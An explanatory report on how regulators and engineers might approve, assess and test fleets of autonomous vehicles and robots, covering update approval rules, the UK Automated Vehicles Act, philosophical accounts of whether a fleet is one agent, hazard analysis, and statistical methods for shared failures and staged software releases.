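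Countries and companies have not agreed on how often AI software should need approval. In 2022 the carmakers' association OICA supported the UN working party's view that a new version of approval-relevant AI software needs approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an audited "AI management system" covering a company's data, training, testing and control of changes, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. The working group had already listed "system updates and thresholds" for later.

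Approving each version would delay urgent repairs and would be unworkable for a fleet that learned as quickly as AgiBot's. But auditing only the procedures could let a version reach the road without anyone outside the company having tested it.

A threshold could also fail if it compared each release only with the one before it. Suppose that an update needs approval if it changes the car's behaviour in 1% of test scenes, and that each release changes 0.5% of them at random. After 20 releases, the share of scenes in which at least one release has changed the car's behaviour is

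$$1 - 0.995^{20} \approx 0.095$$

The car would then behave differently in nearly a tenth of the scenes, though no single update had needed approval. Comparing each release with the last version the authority approved would solve this part of the problem.

Regulation 156 covers vehicle software. A company could halve the number of its helpers, or give them a new screen that makes closed lanes harder to see, without updating any car. An official who checked only the vehicles' software records would not see either change.

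Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also considered approving the driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with lights and tyres. Several manufacturers could then use one approved system without repeating the whole assessment. For evaluating shared software, this would work better than approving each car model from scratch. But the British paper warns that the requirements would be hard to divide, that a supplier might withhold information, and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

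### Britain's two responsible companies

The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, lets ministers authorise a vehicle for use on British roads if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if the vehicle's equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This would appear to allow a helper who answers occasional requests, but not someone who watches a single car, ready to press the brake button.

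Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company is responsible for making sure the vehicle still meets the legal test, including after updates. The government must also set safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

On some journeys under the Act, a person in the vehicle, called the user-in-charge, does not drive but may have to take over. On no-user-in-charge journeys, nobody on board has that role, so the Act provides for a licensed operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. If a tyre burst and the car drove another mile on the damaged wheel, the operator would have to notice the problem and arrange help for the passengers, while the self-driving entity would have to explain why the car kept going.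 One company can be both operator and self-driving entity, but a carmaker could also supply vehicles that a taxi firm operates.

The Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on legal reform, set out a separate licensing scheme for companies that drive vehicles remotely. The scheme included a safety case, a duty to be candid with the regulator, and a criminal offence of remote driving without a licence. The Law Commission also considered how to avoid duplicate checks for companies that both drive vehicles remotely and operate driverless ones.

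Most of the 2024 Act takes effect only when ministers bring it into force, and many details depend on further regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. In July 2026 the lawyer Gardner (2026) still listed the rules for authorisation, operator licensing and monitoring as work to come. The UN rules will probably inform the technical requirements for vehicles, but Britain sets the duties of operators itself.

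### Helper staffing before a blackout

Neither the UN rules nor the British scheme applied to Waymo in December 2025, but they would have divided the work of finding its weakness differently. The table compares the UN rules as adopted with the British scheme as planned.

| Matter to examine | UN rules | British Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the car does if no helper answers | The vehicle's safety case, though the rules have no specific requirement on late help | Authorisation of the vehicle |
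| How many helpers are on duty | Possibly the audit of the manufacturer | The operator's licence |
| How many cars may need help at once | No limit on fleet size in a type approval | Possibly conditions on the operator or the service |
| Who answers police and fire crews | The vehicle's approval, if the manufacturer relies on remote staff | The operator's licence |

An auditor under the UN rules could have asked about staffing, because the safety management system covers vehicles in service. It is less certain that the auditor would have asked about a blackout, because Waymo already forecast its need for helpers from past requests and expected trips, and such a procedure can look thorough without including a day when every signal in a district fails. The rules also place these duties on the manufacturer. If a separate taxi firm employed the helpers, the auditor would have to reach them through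 the manufacturer's contracts.

The British design is more likely to bring staffing to a regulator's attention, since the operator's main job is responding to problems. A licence can also account for fleet growth, whereas a type approval is the same for ten cars or 10,000. But the regulations could still let an operator satisfy the regulator with average response times from ordinary days, and Waymo's average was a matter of seconds.

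Dividing the duties between two companies also creates a risk that both meet their own duties while the service as a whole cannot cope. In the invented fleet used earlier to explain the blackout, 800 cars were on the road, but the 20 helpers could keep up with at most 240 once each car made ten requests an hour. The software developer would be best placed to estimate how often cars would request help, and the operator would know how many helpers there were, but neither could compare the two figures unless they shared them.

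A regulator could prevent this by linking the two permissions. The self-driving entity would have to state how often its cars might request help in a foreseeable emergency and how long they can safely wait. The operator would then have to show that it could answer that many requests in time, or limit the number of cars it sends out.

The Act's separate permits for automated passenger services offer another opportunity, because the authority must first consult the emergency services and traffic authorities it considers likely to be substantially affected. Even without knowing how the software works, fire crews could ask who will move 50 robotaxis during a power cut.

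## Whether a fleet is one agent under existing definitions

The UN rules and the British Act place duties on companies without asking whether a fleet is an agent. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several definitions of agency, and they give different answers for different kinds of fleet. To compare them, imagine four warehouses, each with 100 robots that carry parcels:

* Unlinked copies: every robot runs the same policy and never connects to anything.
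* Pooled learning: each robot acts alone, but a server retrains the shared policy every week on recordings from all of them.
* Cloud planner: one program on a server keeps a map of the warehouse and decides where every robot goes.
* Borrowed help: each robot acts alone and asks a remote person when it gets stuck.

Real fleets mix these arrangements. AgiBot's 96 robots, for example, combined pooled learning with cloud inference.

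### Beliefs and goals at the level of the fleet

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. Under the physical stance, an observer predicts what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts. Under the design stance, which is much easier, the observer assumes that the clock works as designed and will ring at the time set on the dial. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior the intentional stance predicts reliably in many situations really has beliefs and desires.

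This test needs a further condition to exclude ordinary objects. Dennett notes that a lectern stays where it would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs to it does not help us predict anything we did not already know. Similarly, for a fleet to count as one agent, attributing beliefs and goals to the whole fleet must help us predict something that attributing them to each robot does not.

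Suppose robot 7 finds a pallet blocking aisle 3. In the warehouse with the cloud planner, robot 60 turns away from aisle 3 before its own cameras could see the pallet. An observer could have predicted the turn by assuming that the fleet knew about the pallet, but not by considering only what robot 60 had seen. Among the unlinked copies, robot 60 drives up to the pallet. If it then reverses exactly as robot 7 did, the design stance explains why, since both run the same program.

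On Dennett's account, a robot and its fleet could both be agents. He writes that the presence of one pattern "does not rule out the objective presence of another". He was discussing rival interpretations of one person, but the reasoning seems to apply to robots and fleets too.

The San Francisco blackout shows that the method can work badly for a real fleet. Someone who treated Waymo's cars as a single agent that wanted to keep traffic moving would have expected them to pull over as the wait for help grew. Anyone who looked instead at the rule in each car and the number of available helpers would have predicted the cars' behavior that evening much better.

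Christian List and Philip Pettit developed a theory of group agency for organisations such as firms, courts and states. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), their 2011 book gives three conditions that are together enough for a system to be an agent: it has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both and act on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List extends the theory to AI systems. He treats successful prediction of a system's behaviour as evidence of agency, whereas Dennett treats it as what makes the system an agent. On List's view, someone who thinks a fleet is an agent should be able to identify its beliefs and goals.

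The cloud planner easily meets these conditions. The map on the server represents the warehouse, the planner's objective (say, the most parcels per hour) is its goal, and it acts on both by sending orders to the robots. It is less clear that this makes the fleet a *group* agent. Robots that only follow orders contribute no views of their own, so the fleet looks more like one AI system with a hundred bodies. The pooled-learning fleet meets the conditions loosely. Its policy holds what the robots have learned and its training has an objective, but nothing on the server decides what any robot does next.

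In List's view, coordination isn't enough for group agency. When workers go on strike or villagers cooperate, each person remains a separate agent. A robot and the remote helper who guides it around a pallet seem to be cooperating in the same way. The company that runs the warehouse is different because it can plan and pursue profits as an organisation. But it could do so even if its robots were unlinked copies, so the company's agency does not show that its fleet is an agent.

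### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set stricter conditions. An agent must define its own individuality, be an active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth serves its needs, but it fails the second condition because the mother is the active one. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person but fail the third condition because they serve no goal of theirs. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

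Being an active source does not mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Barandiaran and colleagues express the condition with three equations:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S)$$

$S$ is the state of the system, $E$ is the state of its environment, and $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its environment alike. In the third, the system itself changes some of those conditions, $p$, during an interval $T$. A diver and a person who slips off a cliff fall according to the same physics, but only the diver chose to jump. A robot that drives onto a ramp also changes its own conditions, so robots and fleets could plausibly meet the requirement in the third equation.

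The individuality condition is much harder for fleets to meet, and none of the four warehouse fleets meets it. Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes in which each one depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. A living cell is such a network because its reactions build the membrane that keeps them going. In a fleet, people decide what counts as part of a robot, and the operator can add or remove a robot by changing an inventory entry.

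The cloud planner, which makes the fleet look like one agent on Dennett's account, also counts against the fleet being one agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition. In a footnote, they say that an agent's regulation must come from the whole system, not from a part that acts as "a kind of central controller". A part that follows a fixed norm of its own is, in effect, an outside constraint on the rest.

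A robotaxi company comes closer than its fleet to meeting the definition of an agent in *Defining Agency*. Fares pay the mechanics, the mechanics keep the cars running, and the cars earn the fares. Each would soon stop without the others. The definition allows networks of social habits as well as chemical reactions, so a company that cut its costs to avoid bankruptcy might count as regulating itself for its own survival. However, most of the paper's examples are organisms, and applying the definition to a company stretches it.

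### Changing the world and watching what adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. An experimenter could test for this. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly will block the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and on the left with a probability of 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

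$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

If the mouse chooses left, its chance of getting cheese is 0.30. If the experimenters then swap the two probabilities and give it enough rounds to learn of the change, a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. This change in its rule for choosing, not any single move, identifies it as an agent.

To apply the test, an experimenter first draws a diagram of what affects what, then adds a second item next to each one for the rule that governs it. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, without directly changing the others, and observes which of them change in response.

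A diagram of a small fleet has robots A and B side by side, with a dispatcher and a trainer above them. Arrows from the dispatcher to each robot represent job assignments, and arrows from the trainer to each robot represent the shared policy. Arrows from both robots lead down to the number of parcels delivered on time. Between rounds, the trainer receives recordings of the deliveries and the dispatcher receives travel times.

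Suppose someone polishes the warehouse floor, so the robots need twice the distance to stop. Robots A and B may brake for longer because their sensors show that they are still moving, but that response was already part of their policy. Their policy hasn't changed, so neither robot is an agent by this test. After a week of collisions, the trainer produces a policy that brakes earlier, which suggests that the trainer is an agent. The dispatcher also passes the test if it rewrites its rule for assigning jobs because trips now take longer, but not if it follows a fixed timetable.

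A further check is whether something stops adapting when its choices no longer make any difference, as an agent should. This excludes things that change for other reasons. The robots' tyres might wear differently on the polished floor, but they would do so even if the wear had no effect on deliveries. A trainer that merely copied every successful recording might also fail, because its policy would keep changing even if no robot ever installed it. Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process in reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) as an agent, but imitation is a less clear case.

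The method then groups decisions into agents by the goals they serve. It counts the trainer and the dispatcher as one agent if both respond to the number of parcels delivered on time, and as two if the trainer responds to damage and the dispatcher to speed.

However, Kenton and colleagues show that the sorting fails when separate agents have the same goal. In their example, it counts a person and a robot assistant with the same goal as one agent. A shared goal therefore cannot prove that a fleet is one agent, or that a stuck robot and its remote helper are.

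The number of agents identified also depends on how detailed the diagram of the system is. "Discovering Agents" analyses a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each would bring. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents, while a coarser one that leaves out the critic contains one, and the paper treats both as accurate. Drawing a whole fleet as a single box therefore rules out finding several agents inside it.

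### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows whether each of the four warehouse fleets would count as one agent. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Fleet | Dennett | List | Barandiaran and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlinked copies | No | No | No | No |
| Pooled learning | Not within a day, arguably over months | Doubtful | No | Over several updates, if the trainer responds to how well its policies work |
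| Cloud planner | Yes | Yes, though more as one AI system than as a group | No | Yes if the planner revises its rules when their effects change |
| Borrowed help | No | No, only cooperation | No | No, though each helper is an agent |

The accounts differ most on the cloud planner because they have different requirements for where a goal comes from. Dennett and List accept a goal that engineers wrote into a program. Barandiaran and colleagues require norms that arise from the system's need to keep itself going. That requirement is reasonable for explaining how living things differ from machines, but it is less useful for safety. A planner that packs robots into a fire exit to save time is equally dangerous whether or not its survival depends on the time saved.

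Dennett also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about whether a single robot with a finished policy is an agent. Dennett would count it as one if we can predict what it does by assuming that it wants to deliver the parcel without hitting anything. Kenton and colleagues would not, because its policy stays the same when its actions start to have different effects. The polished floor shows why an evaluator might want both views. The assumption that the robot wants to avoid collisions predicts its behavior well until the floor changes, and then the assumption fails without warning.

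A "no" in the table does not mean a fleet is safe. The unlinked copies are not one agent under any account, yet all 100 would make the same mistake if their policy had a flaw. The fleet that relies on human help is not one agent under any account either, and that arrangement failed in San Francisco.

### From a minute to several months

With pooled learning, the number of agents depends on how long an observer watches. Over one minute, robot 7 can drop a parcel without affecting robot 60, so an observer does best to treat them as separate agents. Over three months, the robots receive about 13 new policies, each trained on recordings from all 100. To predict how robot 60 will hold parcels in April, an observer would need to know what had happened to the whole fleet since January.

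Kenton and colleagues account for this delay in their test. Their mouse learns only between rounds, so the experimenters have to repeat the game many times and look at the rule it settles on. For the pooled-learning fleet, a round lasts from one update to the next. A tester who polished the floor on Monday and left on Friday, before the weekly update, would conclude that nothing in the warehouse adapts.

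On one day in April, Waymo's cars entered a closed work zone in Phoenix five times. What happened to the first car did not keep the last one out, so the cars behaved like separate drivers who make the same mistake. By the end of June, an update had changed the software in all of them. That delay can be far shorter. AgiBot's 16-robot fleet typically loaded each new version within a minute of its release, so the robots could go from separate learners to a single learner within a working day.

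The unlinked copies can become part of an agent if we look further back, to the process that created them. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent together. Similarly, engineers who knew about the polished floor would have trained the unlinked robots to brake earlier. The agent then includes the engineers, so its boundary moves from the fleet towards the company.

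An accident investigator, who usually wants to know about the last few seconds before the accident, could reasonably describe a fleet as many agents, while a regulator deciding whether to renew a permit cares about the next year and could reasonably describe the same fleet as a single learner.

### Commands and feedback without agents

Engineers can analyse a fleet without deciding whether it is one agent. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a way to look for hazards in complex systems. Traditional methods divide a system into parts, estimate how often each part fails, and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas argue that this works only if the parts behave the same in isolation as they do together. In systems that depend heavily on software, accidents can happen even when every part meets its requirements.

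One of their examples closely resembles the Wuhan stoppage. A car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries with the engines off, the ferries' movement triggered the devices, which disabled the cars as designed. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

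STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller sends commands to whatever it controls and receives feedback about the effects. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides the analysis into four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards to prevent, and the boundary of the system.
2. Map the controllers, their commands and the feedback they receive.
3. Find the commands that could be unsafe.
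4. Work out how each unsafe command might come about.

For the third step, Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous. Applied to a trainer that sends out a new policy, they would look like this:

* The command is missing. Engineers know how to fix a braking fault but do not send the update, so every robot keeps the fault.
* The command is unsafe. The update contains a new fault.
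* The timing is wrong. Robots switch policies while holding a load.
* The command ends too soon or lasts too long. Installation stops halfway, and half of the robots keep a policy that doesn't work well alongside the new one.

The fourth step is to look for causes, and an important one is that a controller has wrong information. The engineers may send a bad update because operators recorded crushed boxes as successes, or a dispatcher may send a robot into a blocked aisle because the dispatcher's map is old. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) describes such cases as a controller that "incorrectly believes" something, whether the controller is a person or a program. The word sounds like Dennett's, but in STPA it only means that the controller's information is wrong. An analyst can check the dispatcher's map without deciding whether the dispatcher is an agent. Thomas puts human operators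 in the same diagram as automated controllers, so a remote helper would fit in easily.

This approach is more practical than any of the four definitions for choosing what to evaluate. The map of commands shows which robots a faulty server could reach, and it distinguishes a helper who affects one car from a manager who affects all of them. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. Leveson created the method, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

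STPA also has weaknesses. Analysts who mapped only the intended commands would have missed that one Unitree robot could take over another by Bluetooth, because no designer meant the robots to command each other. The method also produces scenarios rather than probabilities. Analysts could use it to find that late answers from helpers might block a road, but not to estimate how many cars that would take.

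### Responsibility and goals that no robot has

The main objection to calling a fleet one agent is that doing so hides which part failed and who is responsible. An engineer can't tell what to repair from the statement "the fleet blocked the ambulance." The San Francisco blackout, for example, exposed problems in both the cars' software and the company's staffing.

List describes how responsibility can disappear inside an organisation. Nearly 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List calls this shortfall a responsibility gap, which arises when something that can act, but can't bear responsibility, causes harm for which nobody else is fully responsible. A fleet that people describe as an agent could easily become something that can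 act but can't bear responsibility.

But List draws almost the opposite lesson, and would close the gap by holding the company itself responsible, along with individuals to the extent of their roles in carrying out the action, authorising it or designing the system. For the blackout, these individuals might be the staff on duty, the managers who kept the service running and the engineers who wrote the cars' rule. Calling the fleet an agent doesn't erase any of these roles, although a company's lawyers might use the description to play them down.

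The case for group responsibility also applies better to companies than to fleets. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) limits such responsibility to organised groups that qualify as *moral* agents, a more demanding standard than having goals. A company can pay compensation or lose its permit, and its directors can consider whether a plan is wrong, whereas a cloud planner that maximises parcels per hour does none of these things.

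List also suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can act as a moral agent or if someone else has agreed to take on its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check quality. It adds that a liability agreement plausibly fills a gap only if there is already a good reason to hold the group responsible. For a robot fleet, both positions leave room for holding the company responsible, which is the simplest answer.

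The main argument for calling a fleet one agent is that it can make decisions and pursue goals that don't appear in any single robot. Suppose three robots pool their observations before one of them enters an aisle, which is safe only if the floor is dry and the shelves are stable. Robot 1 judges that both are true. Robot 2 judges that the floor is dry but the shelves are unstable, and robot 3 judges that the shelves are stable but the floor is wet. A program that takes a vote on each question will find a two-to-one majority for both "dry" and "stable" and send a robot in, although two of the three robots would have stayed out if each had decided alone.

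List cites formal results on this kind of problem, which show that a group's view on an issue does not always follow from its members' views on that issue. A tester who examined the three robots separately would find two cautious machines and one that had misread the aisle, and might never look at the voting program.

STPA could also find that program, because it is a controller that issues a command. The "one agent" description is more useful for predicting what happens after a repair. Suppose the cloud planner parks waiting robots in front of a fire exit because the route to their next jobs is shortest from there. Each robot is only ordered to go to a certain square, so none of the orders show that the goal is to save time. The company then bans parking at that exit. A planner that maximizes parcels per hour will choose the next-best place, which may be in front of another exit. Someone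 who treats the planner and its robots as one agent will expect this and check the other exits first. If the robots had been following a fixed list of parking places, removing the bad one would have solved the problem.

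## How to test the single robot and the whole fleet

Suppose a company runs 1,000 delivery robots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on a given day. The fleet will average one stall every ten days. That average is the same whether the robots stall independently or all 1,000 always stall together because of a shared fault.

If the stalls are independent, two or more robots stall on the same day about once every seven months. All 1,000 practically never do, since the chance on any day is 1 in 10^4000. If the fault is shared, the whole fleet stops together about once every 27 years, and no robot stalls in between. A tester who counted only stalls per robot could not tell which of these problems the company had.

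### Shared and separate failures

Most fleets have some of both. Reliability engineers describe the mix with the beta-factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the others:

$$\beta = \frac{q_{\text{shared}}}{q_{\text{own}} + q_{\text{shared}}}$$

Here $q_{\text{own}}$ is the chance that a robot's own faults stall it on a given day, and $q_{\text{shared}}$ is the chance that a shared fault does. Even a small beta-factor can matter. If each of 1,000 robots stalls once every 100 days on average and beta is 5%, all 1,000 will stop together about once every five and a half years. On an ordinary day staff deal with only nine or ten stalls, so they may wrongly think they know how the fleet fails.

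Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry led much of the work on these failures because they can cancel the benefit of redundancy. If any one of three pumps can cool a reactor, three are much safer than one, unless the same flood can disable them all. Robots in a fleet are not usually spares for one another, so an evaluator also needs to know how many robots a single fault could stop.

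The simplest beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every component, but in Wuhan only about a tenth of Apollo Go's cars seem to have stopped. It would be more useful to estimate a separate figure for each thing the robots share, such as a policy, a map server or a group of helpers, and to record how many robots depend on it.

Those estimates will be rough. The safety standard IEC 61508 derives beta from a checklist about a system's design and operation, and the checklist relies on general assumptions. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of earlier research, describes how an unexpected input or a hardware fault can trigger the same design defect in several pieces of software at once. The review found no method for identifying such failures and defending against them.

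### What a run without failures can prove

If a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial, it gets through $n$ independent trials without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A robot with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. The same calculation shows why it is hard to prove by road testing alone that driverless cars are safe. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a fatality, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

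Running a large fleet quickly produces evidence about individual robots. In 30 days, 1,000 robots supply 30,000 robot-days, and if none of them stalls, the upper bound on the stall rate is 1 in 10,000 per robot per day. But the server they all share has run for only 30 days, so a month without failures rules out only a daily server failure rate above about 10%. To show that the server stops the fleet on fewer than 1 in 10,000 days, the company would need 82 years without a failure, no matter how many robots it added.

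Repeated trials on the same robot also contain less information than their number suggests, because a worn gripper or a badly fitted camera affects all of them. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of trials, $m$ is the number on each robot, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of trials on the same robot. The researchers who trained 96 robots tested each policy in 120 attempts, 60 on each of two robots. If the correlation were 0.05 (an invented figure), those attempts would provide only as much information as about 30 independent ones. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 10%, not 2.5%.

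More attempts on the same two robots would help very little. With this correlation, they could never provide more information than 40 independent trials, whereas three attempts on each of 40 robots would provide about as much as 109. But if all 40 robots ran the same policy, the result would apply only to that policy. An evaluator who wanted to know whether the company's training process reliably produces safe policies would have only one policy to judge it by.

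The order of failures also matters. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) distinguishes isolated failures from consecutive ones, because a run of failures suggests the trials were not independent. A test log should therefore record the time, robot and software version for each failure, not just the total.

### Miles driven on an old version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats test results as evidence of reliability only for the version tested, so each new version needs some road testing of its own. Under this rule, a company that updates its 1,000 robots every week collects only 7,000 robot-days of evidence per version. A week without a stall would rule out only a stall rate above about 1 in 2,300 per robot per day. The company could never prove a rate of 1 in 10,000 this way, even after years without a stall.

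With Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor can keep some of the evidence from the old version. The assessor starts with a few defensible beliefs and works out the least favourable conclusion compatible with them. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the old version is 100 times safer than human drivers. After it drives 69 million miles without a fatality, the assessor can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The table shows how many miles the new version must then drive without a fatality to support the same claim.

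| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed because the assessor started with strong confidence in the old version but has only a weaker belief about how the new one compares with it. If the new version's own simulations and design checks had justified the same confidence, assessing it from scratch would take fewer miles.

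Old evidence can lose much of its value when operating conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through the winter and now faces summer conditions. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter trials without a failure can replace only about 120 summer trials. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

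The value of old miles therefore depends mainly on how strong the case is that an update made nothing worse. Replaying recorded trips might justify 99% confidence for a small correction to a conventional program, but even 80% could be too high for a retrained policy. A company's own confidence in an update is not enough, because Waymo's cars entered freeway work zones again after the company had made changes to prevent it.

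An assessor can also consider the evidence for each component separately. Miles driven before a policy update are still evidence of the brakes' reliability. They are also evidence of the reliability of a separate emergency-stop program if the update did not change it.

### Releasing an update in stages

A company can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how quickly the number of robots can then grow. In one of their examples, an assessor starts out 92% confident that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap, and wants 95% confidence that the next period will be free of mishaps. Any amount of operation without a mishap then justifies five times that amount in the next period.

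Applied to an update for 1,000 robots, the calculation could work like this:

1. Ten robots run the new version for a week. Their 70 robot-days justify another 350.
2. Fifty robots run it for the next week. The total is now 420 robot-days, which justifies another 2,100.
3. Three hundred robots run it for a third week. The total reaches 2,520 and justifies another 12,600, enough for all 1,000 robots to run it for 12 days.

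By then the fleet will have collected more evidence, and if anything goes wrong along the way, the company stops.

Bishop and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit the growth of a fleet. If five vehicles operate for two years without a mishap, those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet will use up the 600 in about ten months. If the factory adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the fleet's record always justifies at least about 15 more months of operation.

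However, 92% confidence that there are no dangerous design faults is hard to reach for a learned policy. Bishop and colleagues do not expect substantial confidence of this kind for driverless cars sold to the public for use on ordinary roads. A small release will also miss faults that appear only in a large fleet. For example, ten robots can run for 100 days without revealing that the server fails when 1,000 robots contact it in the same minute.

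A three-week release is too slow for fixing a dangerous fault. The company could restrict what the robots do in the meantime, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways before installing its June update.

Ali and colleagues argue that a machine that learns through the cloud must keep "a certified path to reject, contain, or roll back" unsafe updates. They want part of that protection on the machine itself, so that a robot can refuse a command that arrives too late, breaks a safety limit or conflicts with its own sensor readings. A bad policy is harder to refuse than a single bad command, because the policy may look normal until the robot meets an unusual situation. However, the robot can store the previous version and return to it.

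Testers could check this path with a harmless fault. Without warning the staff who monitor releases, they might send out an update that makes robots drive at half speed. They would then count how many robots install it before anyone stops it and measure how long the fleet takes to return to normal. Some robots will be offline when the correction goes out, and others will be carrying something. Returning to the old version may also restore whatever fault the update was meant to repair, so testers need to check that the old version is still safe.

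### Tests that need many robots

Testers could cut the connection to 5 cars in one district, then 20, then 50, to see when the fleet would run out of safe places to stop in an outage. They could do this on a closed site or when the streets are nearly empty. They should then restore the connection to all 50 at once, because cars requesting maps, instructions and help at the same time could overload the servers. Ali and colleagues list returning to normal control after an attack on cloud services as an open problem, and recommend certifying the switch to the fallback as well as normal operation.

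Testers can use simulated cars to test the help centre, with some staff set aside for the real ones. They would raise the number of requests until answers took longer than a car could safely wait, and place emergency calls at the same time. They should raise the number in small steps because delays can grow suddenly, as they did in San Francisco. The test should include the managers too, because someone has to notice when the fleet is running out of helpers and take cars off the road.

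Mixing software versions can cause faults that neither version has alone. For example, warehouse robots running the old version might give way to the robot on their right, while those running the new version give way to the robot on their left. Each version works when every robot runs it, but when an old robot meets a new one at a crossing, both may wait forever or both may go. With two versions, testers need to try three pairings (old with old, new with new, and old with new). With four versions, there are ten. An operator can reduce the work by allowing no more than two versions in the same building.

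Once the fleet is in service, operators should watch for faults that happen close together. In the fleet with one independent stall every ten days, two stalls less than ten minutes apart would happen by chance only about once in 39 years, so such a pair is a good reason to look for a shared cause before a third robot stops. In a fleet with ten stalls a day, these pairs would happen about every other day, so the alarm would need a higher threshold.

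In published work, researchers propose these tests more often than they report running them. According to Ali and colleagues' 2026 review, many studies of cloud-connected learning systems show improvements in simulation, but fewer demonstrate a safe release in unfamiliar conditions, during an outage, or with a return to the old version after a bad update. The review grades evidence on a scale from mathematical analysis and simulation, through testbeds and field trials, up to certified services. A simulated outage would show that a fallback can work in principle, but not that a company's staff could use it on a busy evening.

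### What UL 4600 covers

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for judging the safety case of an autonomous product, and its scope is wide enough to include a fleet. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), the standard's third edition, covers vehicles "whether the item is individual or part of a team such as a platoon". The scope text published by GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, includes faults in communications, data processing and supporting infrastructure. It also covers accidental or malicious harm by people, and changes made through updates. The people it names include maintainers and cargo handlers but not remote helpers.

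According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the standard gives assessors a way to judge whether a company's explanation of why its vehicle is safe is credible. It doesn't prescribe a particular design. An assessor could therefore ask what happens when a hundred trucks lose their connection, even if no clause describes that event. But a company could also write a long safety case that concentrates on one truck. UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes the standard, says the safety case for a "fleet-scale autonomous system" answers thousands of questions about how its systems respond. Its examples are perception, prediction, braking, steering and fallback behaviour, all functions of the individual vehicle.

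Much therefore depends on the assessor. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, a company audits itself and then obtains an independent assessment, but the assessor may be one of its own employees. Koopman recommends using an outside organisation. A company that complies receives no special certificate and need not announce its compliance. If a company runs a fleet on public streets, a regulator or fire chief would have good reason to ask it for the results of the outage and overload tests, as well as confirmation that an assessor signed off.

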